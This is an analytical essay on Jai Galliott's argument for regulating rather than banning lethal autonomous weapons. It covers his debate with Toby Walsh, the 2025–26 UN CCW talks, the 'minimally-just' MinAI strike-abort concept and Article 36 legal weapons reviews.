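# Jai Galliott's case for regulating rather than banning lethal autonomous weapons

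## Who Jai Galliott is and what the dispute is about

Jai Galliott is an Australian military ethicist who argues that states should regulate lethal autonomous weapons, often called killer robots, rather than ban them by treaty. He thinks a ban would fail to restrain the people most likely to misuse them and would delay the standards and testing that could make the weapons less dangerous to civilians.

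Galliott used to support the campaign for a ban. In July 2015 he announced that he had changed his mind, in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, an article opposing an open letter that more than 12,000 people had just signed. Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who had helped to launch the letter, published a reply two weeks later. By 2019 the two men were colleagues at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and still disagreed about a ban.

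### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. People still decide to build it, buy it and switch it on, but nobody looks at each particular target and approves the attack.

Specialists often say a person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if they supervise the weapon and can stop it. A weapon with someone on the loop still counts as autonomous, because it will fire if the supervisor does nothing.

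Some weapons of this kind have been in service for years. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, guns that fire thousands of rounds a minute as a last defence against incoming missiles. A crew can work the gun by hand, but in automatic mode a computer searches, detects an object, assesses the threat, aims and fires. Galliott uses the Australian Navy's guns as his example. He says crews rely on them far out at sea, against objects closing fast on the ship, where the risk of killing a civilian is "virtually nil".

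A drone strike in Ukraine shows the other end of the range. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, cites a New York Times report that Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found an Nvidia chip and an onboard AI system in the wreckage. Operators had programmed the drone to fly towards the area, but the software reportedly selected the object to hit without a person making the final choice. The account is second-hand and relies on investigators from one side of the war, so it deserves some caution.

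It is also unclear how common such strikes are. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo said the first reported use of fully autonomous weapons was in Libya in 2021 and called the war in Ukraine the real watershed. But she also said a human operator is still "somehow" in the loop.

The ship's gun and the drone both fit the definition, and much of the dispute is about whether one rule should cover both. *Taming the Killer Robot* (Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, 2022) uses a similar definition, covering machines designed to search for, select and engage targets independently. Governments have not agreed on a definition. Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into AI in weapons, contrasted a broad definition, which includes some existing systems, with the stricter British one. Enemark's *Written Evidence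 (AIW0004)* describes the strict version as seeming to cover only future weapons, each controlled as a whole by an AI far more advanced than any yet built. Under that definition, a defence ministry can truthfully promise not to develop autonomous weapons while still buying weapons with considerable autonomy. Enemark complains that diplomats often end up arguing about what "autonomy" means when they should be asking why a given weapon ought to be allowed or forbidden.

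In *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, submitted to the same inquiry in April 2023, Walsh defines autonomous weapons as those that "identify, track and target without human oversight" and considers further worry about the definition a distraction. He pointed out that UN treaties on nuclear weapons never define a nuclear weapon. He expects states to arrive at an informal line that permits something like the Royal Air Force's Brimstone, a missile that needs no guidance after launch, and excludes weapons that act on their own for minutes, hours or days. That line is sensible, but the naval gun is hard to classify under it because each engagement lasts seconds, while the gun may stay switched on for much longer.

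### The law, and the forum where states argue about it

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and two of its duties come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets apart from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both duties already bind anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, but people disagree about whether they are enough. Walsh says they are not, because they do little to prevent cheap weapons from spreading to terrorists or wars from starting by accident.

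Another duty applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review. *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) records that Australia has committed itself to such reviews for all new weapons. Galliott's alternative to a ban relies heavily on reviews of this kind.

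States discuss new rules for autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a general treaty to which states attach separate protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. It has five protocols so far, and many governments have wanted a sixth on autonomous weapons. Since 2017, the discussions have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a meeting of state delegations. The group can make recommendations but cannot make law.

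ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any one of the CCW's 128 member states can block an agreement, because the treaty body decides by consensus. At the review conference of November 2026, a clear majority backed talks on a binding protocol. Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the meeting agreed only to two more years of discussion.

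Australia has not been among the states pressing for a ban. According to SafeGround's *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020), the government considered a ban premature, though it acknowledged considerable risks in the technology. Galliott's view is stronger, because he considers a general ban the wrong instrument, whereas the government's position leaves room for one later.

### "Meaningful human control"

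The phrase "meaningful human control" recurs throughout the debate. A British campaign group called Article 36 introduced it as a demand. The group took its name from the treaty's Article 36, which does not contain the phrase.

"Meaningful human control" roughly means that people should keep real, informed control over the use of force, though states and scholars still disagree about what that takes. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), an essay by the law lecturer Masoud Zamani, traces the phrase to a 2013 policy paper on Britain's approach to unmanned systems. Zamani finds two uses of it there. The first is a request that the British government commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", which sounds like a standard for how soldiers should use a weapon. The second is a request that Britain not develop systems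 that could attack without such control, which uses the phrase to define a class of forbidden weapons. By May 2014 the phrase had become a standard term in the CCW's discussions.

A government could carefully carry out the review that the treaty's Article 36 requires, conclude that an autonomous weapon is lawful, and still have built a weapon that the campaign organisation Article 36 wants banned.

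### The campaign and the letter of July 2015

Two groups were already arguing for a ban before the letter appeared. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control is a network of academics and other specialists concerned with military robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is an international coalition of organisations that wants a treaty. Human Rights Watch is a member, and Mary Wareham, who worked for both Human Rights Watch and the campaign, later became one of Galliott's sharper critics.

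Walsh came to the subject from the technical side. By his own account he has spent forty years researching AI, and he organised debates on AI in weapons at the field's two leading conferences in 2013 and 2014. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell announced the open letter in Buenos Aires in July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had helped to organise it. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed at launch. By January 2016, according to Stop Killer Robots, those figures had reached 3,037 and more than 17,000.

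The signatories feared an arms race. They defined autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", and thought such weapons were years away, not decades. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had backed the treaties that banned nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. They argued that AI researchers should do the same for their own field.

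In the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the signatories call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" appears to allow defensive systems such as the naval gun, and "beyond meaningful human control" allows weapons with a good deal of automation, as long as people stay properly in charge. So the signatories were asking for less than an end to military AI, and less than a ban on every weapon that fits the broad definition. The demand does not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", so it is unclear exactly which weapons the ban would cover.

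Galliott's article came out on 30 July, within days of the launch. He called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless", and invited the signatories to join him on the "dark side" in arguing for regulation. Walsh (2015) replied on 14 August in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*. He wrote that he was pleased to read the article even though he disagreed with it "profoundly", and set out to answer its arguments one by one.

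In 2017 Walsh organised a second open letter, from the founders of AI and robotics companies. That November he led a group of AI experts working in Australia who wrote to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. He warned in UNSW's *Killer robots Australia's AI leaders urge PM to support a ban* (2017) that without a ban there would be an arms race to build ever more capable autonomous weapons.

### Galliott's career and the course of his views

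Jai Galliott is a former officer of the Royal Australian Navy, according to the Modern War Institute's *Jai Galliott*, a profile from his time as a fellow there in 2018–19. The ship's gun he wrote about in his 2015 article came from his former service. His book *Military Robots: Mapping the Moral Landscape* was also published in 2015. He later led the Values in Defence and Security Technology Group at UNSW Canberra, the part of the university within the Australian Defence Force Academy. He edited *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Oxford University Press, 2021) with the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh and the law professor Jens David Ohlin.

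By July 2022 Galliott was working for the Defence Science and Technology Group, part of Australia's Department of Defence, where he led a team on "socio-technical futures". *Taming the Killer Robot*, published that month, asks readers to trust that the armed forces of democratic countries test new technology thoroughly, and two of its three authors worked for a defence department. The argument may still be right, but the evidence for that premise should come from another source.

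Accounts of his earlier support for a ban differ slightly, and his own is the safer one to rely on. In 2015 Galliott wrote that he was among the hundreds of people who had backed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the early days of the debate. Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, an early 2019 article, adds that he signed an open letter calling for a pre-emptive ban, but does not identify the letter. It was almost certainly not the July 2015 letter, which he attacked almost as soon as it came out.

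Since then his position has developed as follows:

- 2015: he breaks with the campaign and asks for "more effective and practical regulation" of what he regards as highly automated systems.
- 2018: with Jason Scholz he proposes "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, a weapon function that only calls off attacks on protected people, objects and sites.
- 2019: he begins a five-year, $9 million project, with Defence backing, on building ethical and legal limits into military systems while engineers are still designing them.
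- 2020: he and Scholz publish "The Case for Ethical AI in the Military", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*.
- 2022: with Massimiliano Cappuccio and Austin Wyatt he sets out eleven ethical principles to replace the proposed ban, and recommends international regulation of the design, development and deployment of every such weapon.

The MinAI article is in a winter 2018 journal issue, but Galliott and colleagues cite it as 2019. Brief web and news searches found no statement by Galliott on the ban after July 2022. His views on the drones in Ukraine since then, and on the latest failure in Geneva, are not known.

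## Why Galliott opposes a treaty ban

Galliott has made two different cases against a ban. In 2015 he argued that the weapons were nothing new, that their critics were really afraid of something impossible, and that UN bans do not work. In 2022, with Cappuccio and Wyatt, he argued that a ban on this particular technology would backfire. The later case is stronger, although several of its points also count against regulation.

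### The 2015 exchange with Walsh

Walsh counted four arguments in the 2015 article. One, that no robot can really kill without human involvement, is about what human control means, and the other three are about the ban itself.

The naval gun fits the signatories' definition of an autonomous weapon, but Galliott wrote that nobody objects to it. He therefore asked why states could not rely on existing laws, which he said already limit such weapons to narrow circumstances.

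In his reply in The Conversation, Walsh wrote that this "completely misses the point". The signatories had asked for a ban on offensive weapons only, and the gun defends a ship. He added that it made no difference whether the weapons already existed. China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the UN ban on them, and anti-personnel mines existed before the treaty against them.

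Walsh is right that states can ban a weapon they already have. His distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is weaker, because it often depends on how people use the weapon. A quadcopter that attacks anything moving near a trench defends the trench, but a soldier could send the same aircraft into a village.

But the naval gun doesn't support Galliott's case much either. By his own account, it is safe because of where crews use it, so we can infer little from its record about a drone over a town. If anything, the example supports strict rules on where and when armed forces may switch such weapons on.

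Galliott also thought many of the signatories were really worried about sentient robots, which he was sure nobody would ever build. He suggested that people may have a soul that no machine can replicate, or that some of what the brain does may not be computation, in which case no program could reproduce it. Philosophers dispute both ideas, and neither justifies his confidence that sentient robots "will never happen".

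The ban's supporters do not need to settle that question. Walsh replied that the letter does not discuss sentience, and that "stupid AI" in a weapon would be bad enough. He was worried about swarms of armed quadcopters, using technology that was practically on the shelves of hardware stores. The drone that reportedly picked out a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is much closer to Walsh's worry than to the one Galliott dismissed.

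Finally, Galliott claimed that UN bans are "virtually useless". He argued that people still lose legs to recently laid landmines because "bad guys" don't play by the rules. Walsh replied that the bans on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers had been very successful. He admitted that some states had broken or never joined the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but argued that stigma had still limited the use of all three. He also pointed out that 46 million anti-personnel mines had been destroyed since the landmine treaty.

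Walsh's argument is stronger. A new landmine injury shows that the ban did not stop every mine, but Galliott needed to show that the ban had not reduced injuries. Walsh's figure is not conclusive, since it counts mines destroyed rather than injuries prevented. The landmine treaty also looks less secure than it did in 2015. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because of the threat from Russia. That suggests a narrower version of Galliott's complaint, that governments may abandon a ban once they think they need the weapon.

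### The missing endpoint

Walsh thought the article's "central weakness" was that Galliott never discussed how an arms race in AI weapons would end, even though the signatories' main argument was that it would end in disaster. Walsh wrote that anyone who opposes the ban should "explain clearly what endpoint they are proposing instead".

He also complained that Galliott had dismissed the ban's supporters as scaremongers. The supporters he listed included thousands of AI and robotics experts, the ambassadors of Germany and Japan and, "for the time being", the US Department of Defense. A list of supporters doesn't prove much, and he was right to hedge about the Department of Defense, since by November 2026 the United States was among the governments resisting binding rules.

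In their 2022 paper, Galliott and colleagues expect that a group of closely aligned armed forces would adopt ethical principles first. They suggest the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or a European alliance. They also want states to agree on how their autonomous weapons should interact, so that machines from opposing sides do not escalate an unintended clash.

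Walsh's question is still mostly unanswered. An agreement among allies would deal with one real danger of an arms race, but it would not restrain their rivals, and the paper gives Russia and China no obvious reason to join. The paper also accepts that terrorist groups can already afford the cheapest and least safe models.

### Four flaws in a ban

In the 2022 paper, Galliott and colleagues argue mainly against Walsh's second open letter, from 2017. They find two worries behind it and call both reasonable. One is that soldiers will lose their moral skills and commanders will stop feeling the human toll of war. The other is that AI will never be accurate enough to meet the duties of distinction and proportionality.

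They argue that these worries justify a complete ban only if armed forces can never regulate the weapons properly, which they think campaigners simply assume. But Walsh had given a reason that doesn't depend on this assumption, since he could trust the Australian Navy completely and still fear what happens when cheap autonomous weapons spread to everyone else.

Galliott and colleagues say that the campaigners' position suffers from four flaws, which they call ethical, methodological, political and motivational.

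Galliott's ethical objection to a ban is that it would delay weapons that could make war less cruel. The paper argues that military AI can select targets more accurately and leave a better record of who did what. It also argues that armed forces would sometimes have a duty to use autonomous weapons. It cites Duncan MacIntosh, who imagines villagers switching on a robot to kill invaders who would otherwise inflict great indignity on them. MacIntosh holds that a rightful killing must be "under the control of morality", but that a human need not control it directly.

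Direct human control has not kept civilians safe. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and reports that people still control such weapons, though very remotely. So it is fair to compare autonomous weapons with what soldiers actually do rather than with perfect human judgment. But the Sudanese figure does not show that removing the operator would save anyone. Armed forces could also get some of the promised accuracy from software that helps a person aim, or from MinAI, which only calls off attacks. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would cover neither.

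Some opponents would object even to a perfectly accurate machine. Georgia Hinds is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions. She told NPR that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "a moral red line", and that better technology cannot fix the problem. She and MacIntosh directly disagree on this, and test results won't resolve their disagreement.

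Galliott and colleagues argue that presuming military AI is untrustworthy is a methodological flaw. If everyone presumes this, researchers cannot collect the data that would show whether it is true. They add that the presumption would also harm civilian projects, which use much of the same technology.

This argument is partly right, since engineers can't run field trials of a complete weapon they may not build. But the overlap with civilian technology also weakens it. If driverless cars and armed vehicles use nearly the same software, engineers can learn a good deal about its reliability from the cars. How much research a ban would stop also depends on its wording, since a treaty could forbid the use and production of a weapon but still allow laboratory work on recognition software.

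The political flaw is the most substantial of the four, and in discussing it the paper drops Galliott's 2015 claim that bans are useless. It names blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines as weapons that states have "successfully banned". Walsh had used both examples against Galliott seven years earlier. Galliott now holds that bans can work, but that autonomous weapons are poorly suited to one.

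Galliott opposes a treaty ban because autonomous weapons are harder to single out than landmines. A landmine is a distinct object, while an autonomous weapon is often an ordinary vehicle or aircraft with different software. A government could develop the software for a drone that a pilot normally flies, or adapt a civilian program. Definitions of autonomy also differ in their technical details. Galliott and colleagues therefore predict that a ban would cover either every autonomous technology or none.

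Inspectors also could not tell whether a weapon is autonomous unless its owner gave them deep technical access. The paper warns that states and private militias would respond with "highly secretive programmes" and pass the weapons off as civilian or non-lethal technology.

Much of this is persuasive, and Walsh only partly answers the problem of definition by arguing that the nuclear treaties work without one. A nuclear warhead is hard to mistake for anything else, but two drones with identical hardware can differ only in whether the software waits for someone's approval before attacking.

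Galliott argues that a ban would leave autonomous weapons to developers with less motivation to make them reliable. Companies that supply democratic armed forces have legal duties and good reasons to abandon an unreliable system, but developers working for a rogue militia may not care. He also argues that a blanket condemnation would discourage engineers who are sincerely trying to reduce civilian harm.

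But a militia that ignores a ban will also ignore a safety standard. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. She sees this as a danger of leaving the weapons without binding rules, while Galliott and colleagues see it as a reason to keep responsible developers in the field. A ban could reach commercial arms makers, so which policy would leave militias with fewer weapons probably depends on how many of their weapons come from those companies. Galliott and colleagues do not estimate that number in the paper.

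### Whether regulation avoids the same problems

Galliott and colleagues propose regulating every autonomous weapon, but states would first have to decide which weapons count as autonomous, and they would need much the same definition for a ban. A government could avoid the rules by calling its drone remotely piloted and adding the autonomous software later, which is how Galliott and colleagues expect governments to cheat on a ban.

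Checking compliance could be even harder. An inspector enforcing a ban must find out whether a weapon can attack without approval, while one enforcing a safety standard must also find out how well it attacks, for example how often it mistakes an ambulance for a military truck. Armed forces guard such test data closely because an enemy could use it to work out how to fool the weapon.

Galliott and colleagues count it as an advantage that legitimate leaders can change a weapon's behaviour during a mission, "even seconds before impacting the target". But such software updates make certification even less reliable, because a weapon certified in March may behave differently by June.

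Regulation has the clear advantage that classification mistakes do less harm than they would under a ban. If a treaty wrongly classes a useful defensive system as autonomous, a ban prohibits it, while regulation only adds some testing. Under regulation, governments would have less reason to fight over the definition or to hide what they were building.

A state could also do much of the checking itself, through Article 36 reviews, without admitting foreign inspectors, but other states would then have to take its word for the result. Galliott and his co-authors would prefer certification based on international standards set by a body such as the UN, and suggest joint criteria among allied armed forces as an alternative. But a UN body could not check much without the technical access that they expect states to withhold under a ban, and criteria agreed among allies would not apply to anyone else.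 Their points about definition and verification are a reason to expect some weapons to escape any treaty, but only a modest reason to prefer regulation.

### The Geneva talks in 2025 and 2026

Diplomats in Geneva have spent the past three years on a document that could become either a ban or a set of regulations. In 2023 the CCW's member states told the Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. From 2024 the Netherlands, as the group's chair, developed these elements in a "rolling text", a draft it revised from session to session.

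In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

Many of these governments favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Such a treaty could allow the naval gun, with limits on its use, and still forbid weapons that nobody can adequately control.

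The group finished its work in early September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in Arab News, reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. This counts against the claim that definitions are too contested for a treaty, although the text is part of a non-binding report.

It is also unclear how much the governments really agreed on. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, called the report "heavily watered-down". Human Rights Watch was more hopeful. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it said the report understated the group's progress but was still enough to start negotiations on.

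The member states had to decide on those negotiations at the review conference of 16–20 November. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a strict mandate. The group, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

The United States largely preferred to let each country impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, and Britain did not join the 50, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. NPR reports that the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines at the conference, and it names Israel among the countries reluctant to accept binding rules.

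Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The majority's proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, then shrank as the week went on. Løvold describes the main steps:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
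- At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided.
- By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold's employer campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press story carried by ABC News confirms that states made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it either positively or negatively.

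The outcome fits one part of Galliott's case and weakens another. He expected that the governments a treaty most needs to restrain would not cooperate, and Russia did not. But he and his co-authors wrote that the demand for a ban had "greatly contributed to delaying constructive discussions" about military AI ethics. In November, Russia reportedly objected to restrictions as well as prohibitions, and to negotiating at all, so the demand for a total ban was not what stopped the talks. The binding international regulation that Galliott might have welcomed failed along with the ban.

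### Whether the choice is still "ban or regulate"

Galliott and colleagues accuse campaigners of falsely claiming that states must either halt all autonomous weapons or carry on and ignore the risks. Few participants now describe the choice that way. The group Article 36 wants some systems prohibited and states obliged to take active steps to keep control of the others. Stop Killer Robots still asks visitors to its website to call for "a treaty banning killer robots", but it describes its policy as new international law "to ensure human control over force". Even the 2015 signatories asked for less than a total ban.

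The "indiscriminate ban" that the 2022 paper criticizes is broader than what its leading opponents want. A two-tier treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and permit others, would also avoid some of the four flaws. Engineers could keep developing and testing the permitted weapons, and honest contractors would have lawful work. The political flaw would remain and might get worse, since states would have to agree on which weapons are autonomous and then on which of those to prohibit.

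Galliott and the campaigners still disagree about whether states should rule out any autonomous weapon in advance, however well it performs in tests. Hinds would do so on moral grounds and Walsh because he fears an arms race, while Galliott would judge each system on its design, testing and use. The two sides are closer on international rules than the slogans suggest, because Galliott also calls for such rules in the 2022 paper. A two-tier treaty would be closer to his published position on this than the national controls the United States prefers.

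Campaigners may now leave the CCW. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to launch the 2015 letter, responded to the November result with *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a statement whose title continues "We must take the issue elsewhere". Campaigners could seek a treaty outside the CCW, as the states that wanted to ban landmines did in the 1990s. Such a treaty could restore the prohibitions that Russia rejected, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not sign it. Its supporters would then rely on stigma to influence governments that had never accepted the rules.

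## Safeguards, legal reviews and principles in place of a ban

Galliott's most concrete alternative to a ban is MinAI, the "minimally-just" AI that he and Jason Scholz proposed in 2018. Its only function is to cancel a strike that a person has ordered. He also wants legal reviews to cover the decisions a weapon's software makes, and a set of ethical principles for the armed forces that buy such weapons.

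### How MinAI would call off a strike

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) start from disasters with ordinary weapons, such as a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it, or a missile that hits a Red Cross facility. Many weapons already carry an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides them to the target. Galliott and Scholz ask why the seeker could not also recognise a red cross and abort the strike.

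Suppose a commander orders a missile strike on a building that intelligence officers believe is an ammunition store. In fact a medical team moved in the night before and painted a red cross on the roof. With MinAI, the strike would go roughly like this:

1. People choose the building through the normal targeting process and give the missile its position. The missile plays no part in the choice.
2. As the missile approaches, its seeker scans the target area. Software looks for a short list of protected things: symbols such as the red cross, signals of surrender, and the stored locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.
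3. The software detects the cross. Nobody told it to expect one there, so it triggers a failsafe and the missile calls off the attack.
4. The system logs the event, so that people can review it later.

The software reacts only to protected things that were not specified in advance. If the targeting staff already know about the cross and have concluded that it is a trick, they can still go ahead with the attack. MinAI therefore guards against attacks made in ignorance, but it would not stop a commander from knowingly attacking a hospital.

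Galliott and Scholz admit that some of these things are harder to recognise than others. A red cross has a fixed design, while frightened people surrender in many different ways. The passenger train in their own example carries no protective symbol, and neither does a family in an ordinary house. They also don't explain where a missile should go after it abandons its target, which could matter a great deal over a city.

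### Why they prefer the narrower system

MaxAI, a "maximally-just" system, is at the other end of the range. It reasons about everything ethics permits, including whether to attack. Galliott and Scholz's main example is the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. When one part of the robot proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which Arkin expressed in formal logic, and lets the robot act only if they permit it. The governor therefore has to handle difficult questions like proportionality.

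Unlike MinAI, MaxAI could take lethal action that ethics requires, even where its engineers had not foreseen the need. But Galliott and Scholz think it is more likely to make fatal errors of its own, especially when interests conflict. They conclude that armed forces are morally justified in building MinAI now, while MaxAI is at best an optional good.

The best argument for MinAI is that its mistakes are less dangerous than those of MaxAI, which could start an attack that no person ordered. If MinAI mistakes a billboard for a red cross, it needlessly calls off a strike. If it misses a real cross, the missile hits the same building it would have hit without MinAI.

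Calling off a strike can also lead to deaths, for example when soldiers under fire have called for help. And when the missile fails to recognise a cross, civilians are no worse off only if people checked the target as carefully as they did before MinAI. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the possible consequences of MinAI. A targeting officer might approve a doubtful strike because the missile is supposed to catch any mistake.

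There is a little experimental evidence on how such software affects people. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* describes simulated battlefield scenarios that Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran in 2024. Participants chose whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled the objects on their screen. In simple situations, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels did not significantly improve or worsen their decisions. This is only weak reassurance about complacency, because confusing situations are the dangerous ones and a label is different from a veto. The result does suggest that MinAI has the advantage of working even if nobody pays attention to a warning.

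Galliott and Scholz's other reasons have weakened more with time. In 2018 they doubted that neural networks could cope with open environments such as roads and war zones, or that powerful enough computers would fit in a disposable weapon. AI has improved greatly since then, but a system that can start an attack can still make worse mistakes than one that can only cancel it.

### False crosses and fooled software

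An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store to protect it. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, a war crime in which fighters pretend to have protected status, but they accept that some fighters will do it. They suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross, which would expose the false ones. The targeting staff could then order the strike again and set the weapon to allow for the cross. This would work reasonably well for a building, but a truck with a false cross could be far away by the time anyone had checked.

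The enemy could also damage the seeker. Galliott and Scholz argue that anyone who does this in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian site, so the target doesn't need MinAI's protection. That seems hasty, because an air-defence crew parked beside a hospital could blind the seeker to save itself, and the hospital would lose its protection too.

Some images can also fool the software but not people. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, who altered a stop sign so that it looked merely worn to people. Their software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. Someone could use the same method to keep a missile from detecting a real red cross, or to paint one that only a missile would detect.

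Galliott and Scholz answer with a second experiment, in which Jiajun Lu and colleagues used software that first finds a sign in a scene and then identifies it. It recognised the altered stop signs every time. According to Lu's team, the first experiment skipped the finding step because people had cropped the images by hand. Galliott and Scholz infer that no single trick is likely to work at every angle, distance and light level, though they call for more research. The title of Lu's paper is more cautious, stating that standard detectors "Aren't (Currently) Fooled".

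### Legal reviews as a means of regulation

Adding MinAI to a missile changes how the missile works, so a state that belongs to Additional Protocol I would have to review it again under Article 36, even if it had already passed. Galliott and Scholz rely here on the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which extends the duty of review to weapons a state has modified.

Reviewers have usually examined a weapon's technical performance and assumed that people would decide when to use it. MinAI moves part of that decision into software, so reviewers would have to test the software's decisions as well. For the missile, they would presumably measure how often it recognises a red cross through smoke or from a steep angle, and how often it detects one that isn't there.

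Galliott and Scholz also suggest that MinAI could become a recommended standard in weapons reviews worldwide. States would share the data and algorithms, including images of red crosses in realistic settings. Sharing them would make MinAI cheaper for poorer countries and put moral pressure on arms companies that left it out. It would also let outsiders attack the software and expose its weaknesses, which Galliott and Scholz expect to make it more secure.

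But an Article 36 review determines whether the law prohibits a weapon, and a missile would not fail merely because it lacks MinAI. States would have to agree on a new rule to make the standard binding, so even this form of regulation would eventually need the kind of agreement they have failed to reach in Geneva.

In April 2016 the organisation Article 36 gave CCW delegates a briefing paper arguing against relying on national weapons reviews. The organisation knew of fewer than thirty states with a review process, and found no evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. The reviewers are mostly small teams of lawyers, who may lack the technical knowledge to assess complicated software. A government may also review a weapon only after deciding to buy it.

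The organisation's most important objection was that reviewers can apply only existing rules, and no clear rule sets out how much human control a weapon needs. Even with better reviewers, two conscientious states could review the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) still includes national reviews, as one way to carry out its proposed treaty requiring human control. Changes to software would trigger a new review, as would connecting an armed drone to a separate computer that gives it targets, even if the drone itself stayed the same. This proposal keeps most of what is useful in Galliott's plan and gives reviewers a common rule to apply.

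Australia now has its own fairly detailed system. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) tells staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop or acquire AI for a weapon. The advice determines whether the weapon needs a review and at which stages. If staff follow the policy, lawyers should be involved well before the government commits to a purchase. A named official is accountable for each AI system and must document its risks and limits before handing it to another official.

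The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) describes the policy as "more like a statement of intent". A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, drafted five sets of procedures for units because official doctrine had not yet supplied them.

Australia has also convened three expert meetings since 2023 on how to review autonomous weapons. The second drew experts from eight states. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who had led a research project with Galliott, co-wrote the meeting's report, which barnoldlaw (2024) quotes in *Weapons*. Such meetings may gradually make reviews more consistent, but states share their methods voluntarily and do not have to change them.

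SafeGround, an Australian member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, thinks the government uses legal reviews to avoid the subject of human control. In 2019 a senior defence official told the Senate that all Australian weapons would comply with the law. SafeGround argues that fully autonomous weapons cannot comply, so Australia would lose nothing by renouncing them. But the government does not accept that premise and prefers to judge each weapon individually.

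### From MinAI to weapons that choose targets

Galliott and Scholz use MinAI as an argument against banning AI in weapons. It is a good argument against a ban that broad, but few campaigners seem to want one.

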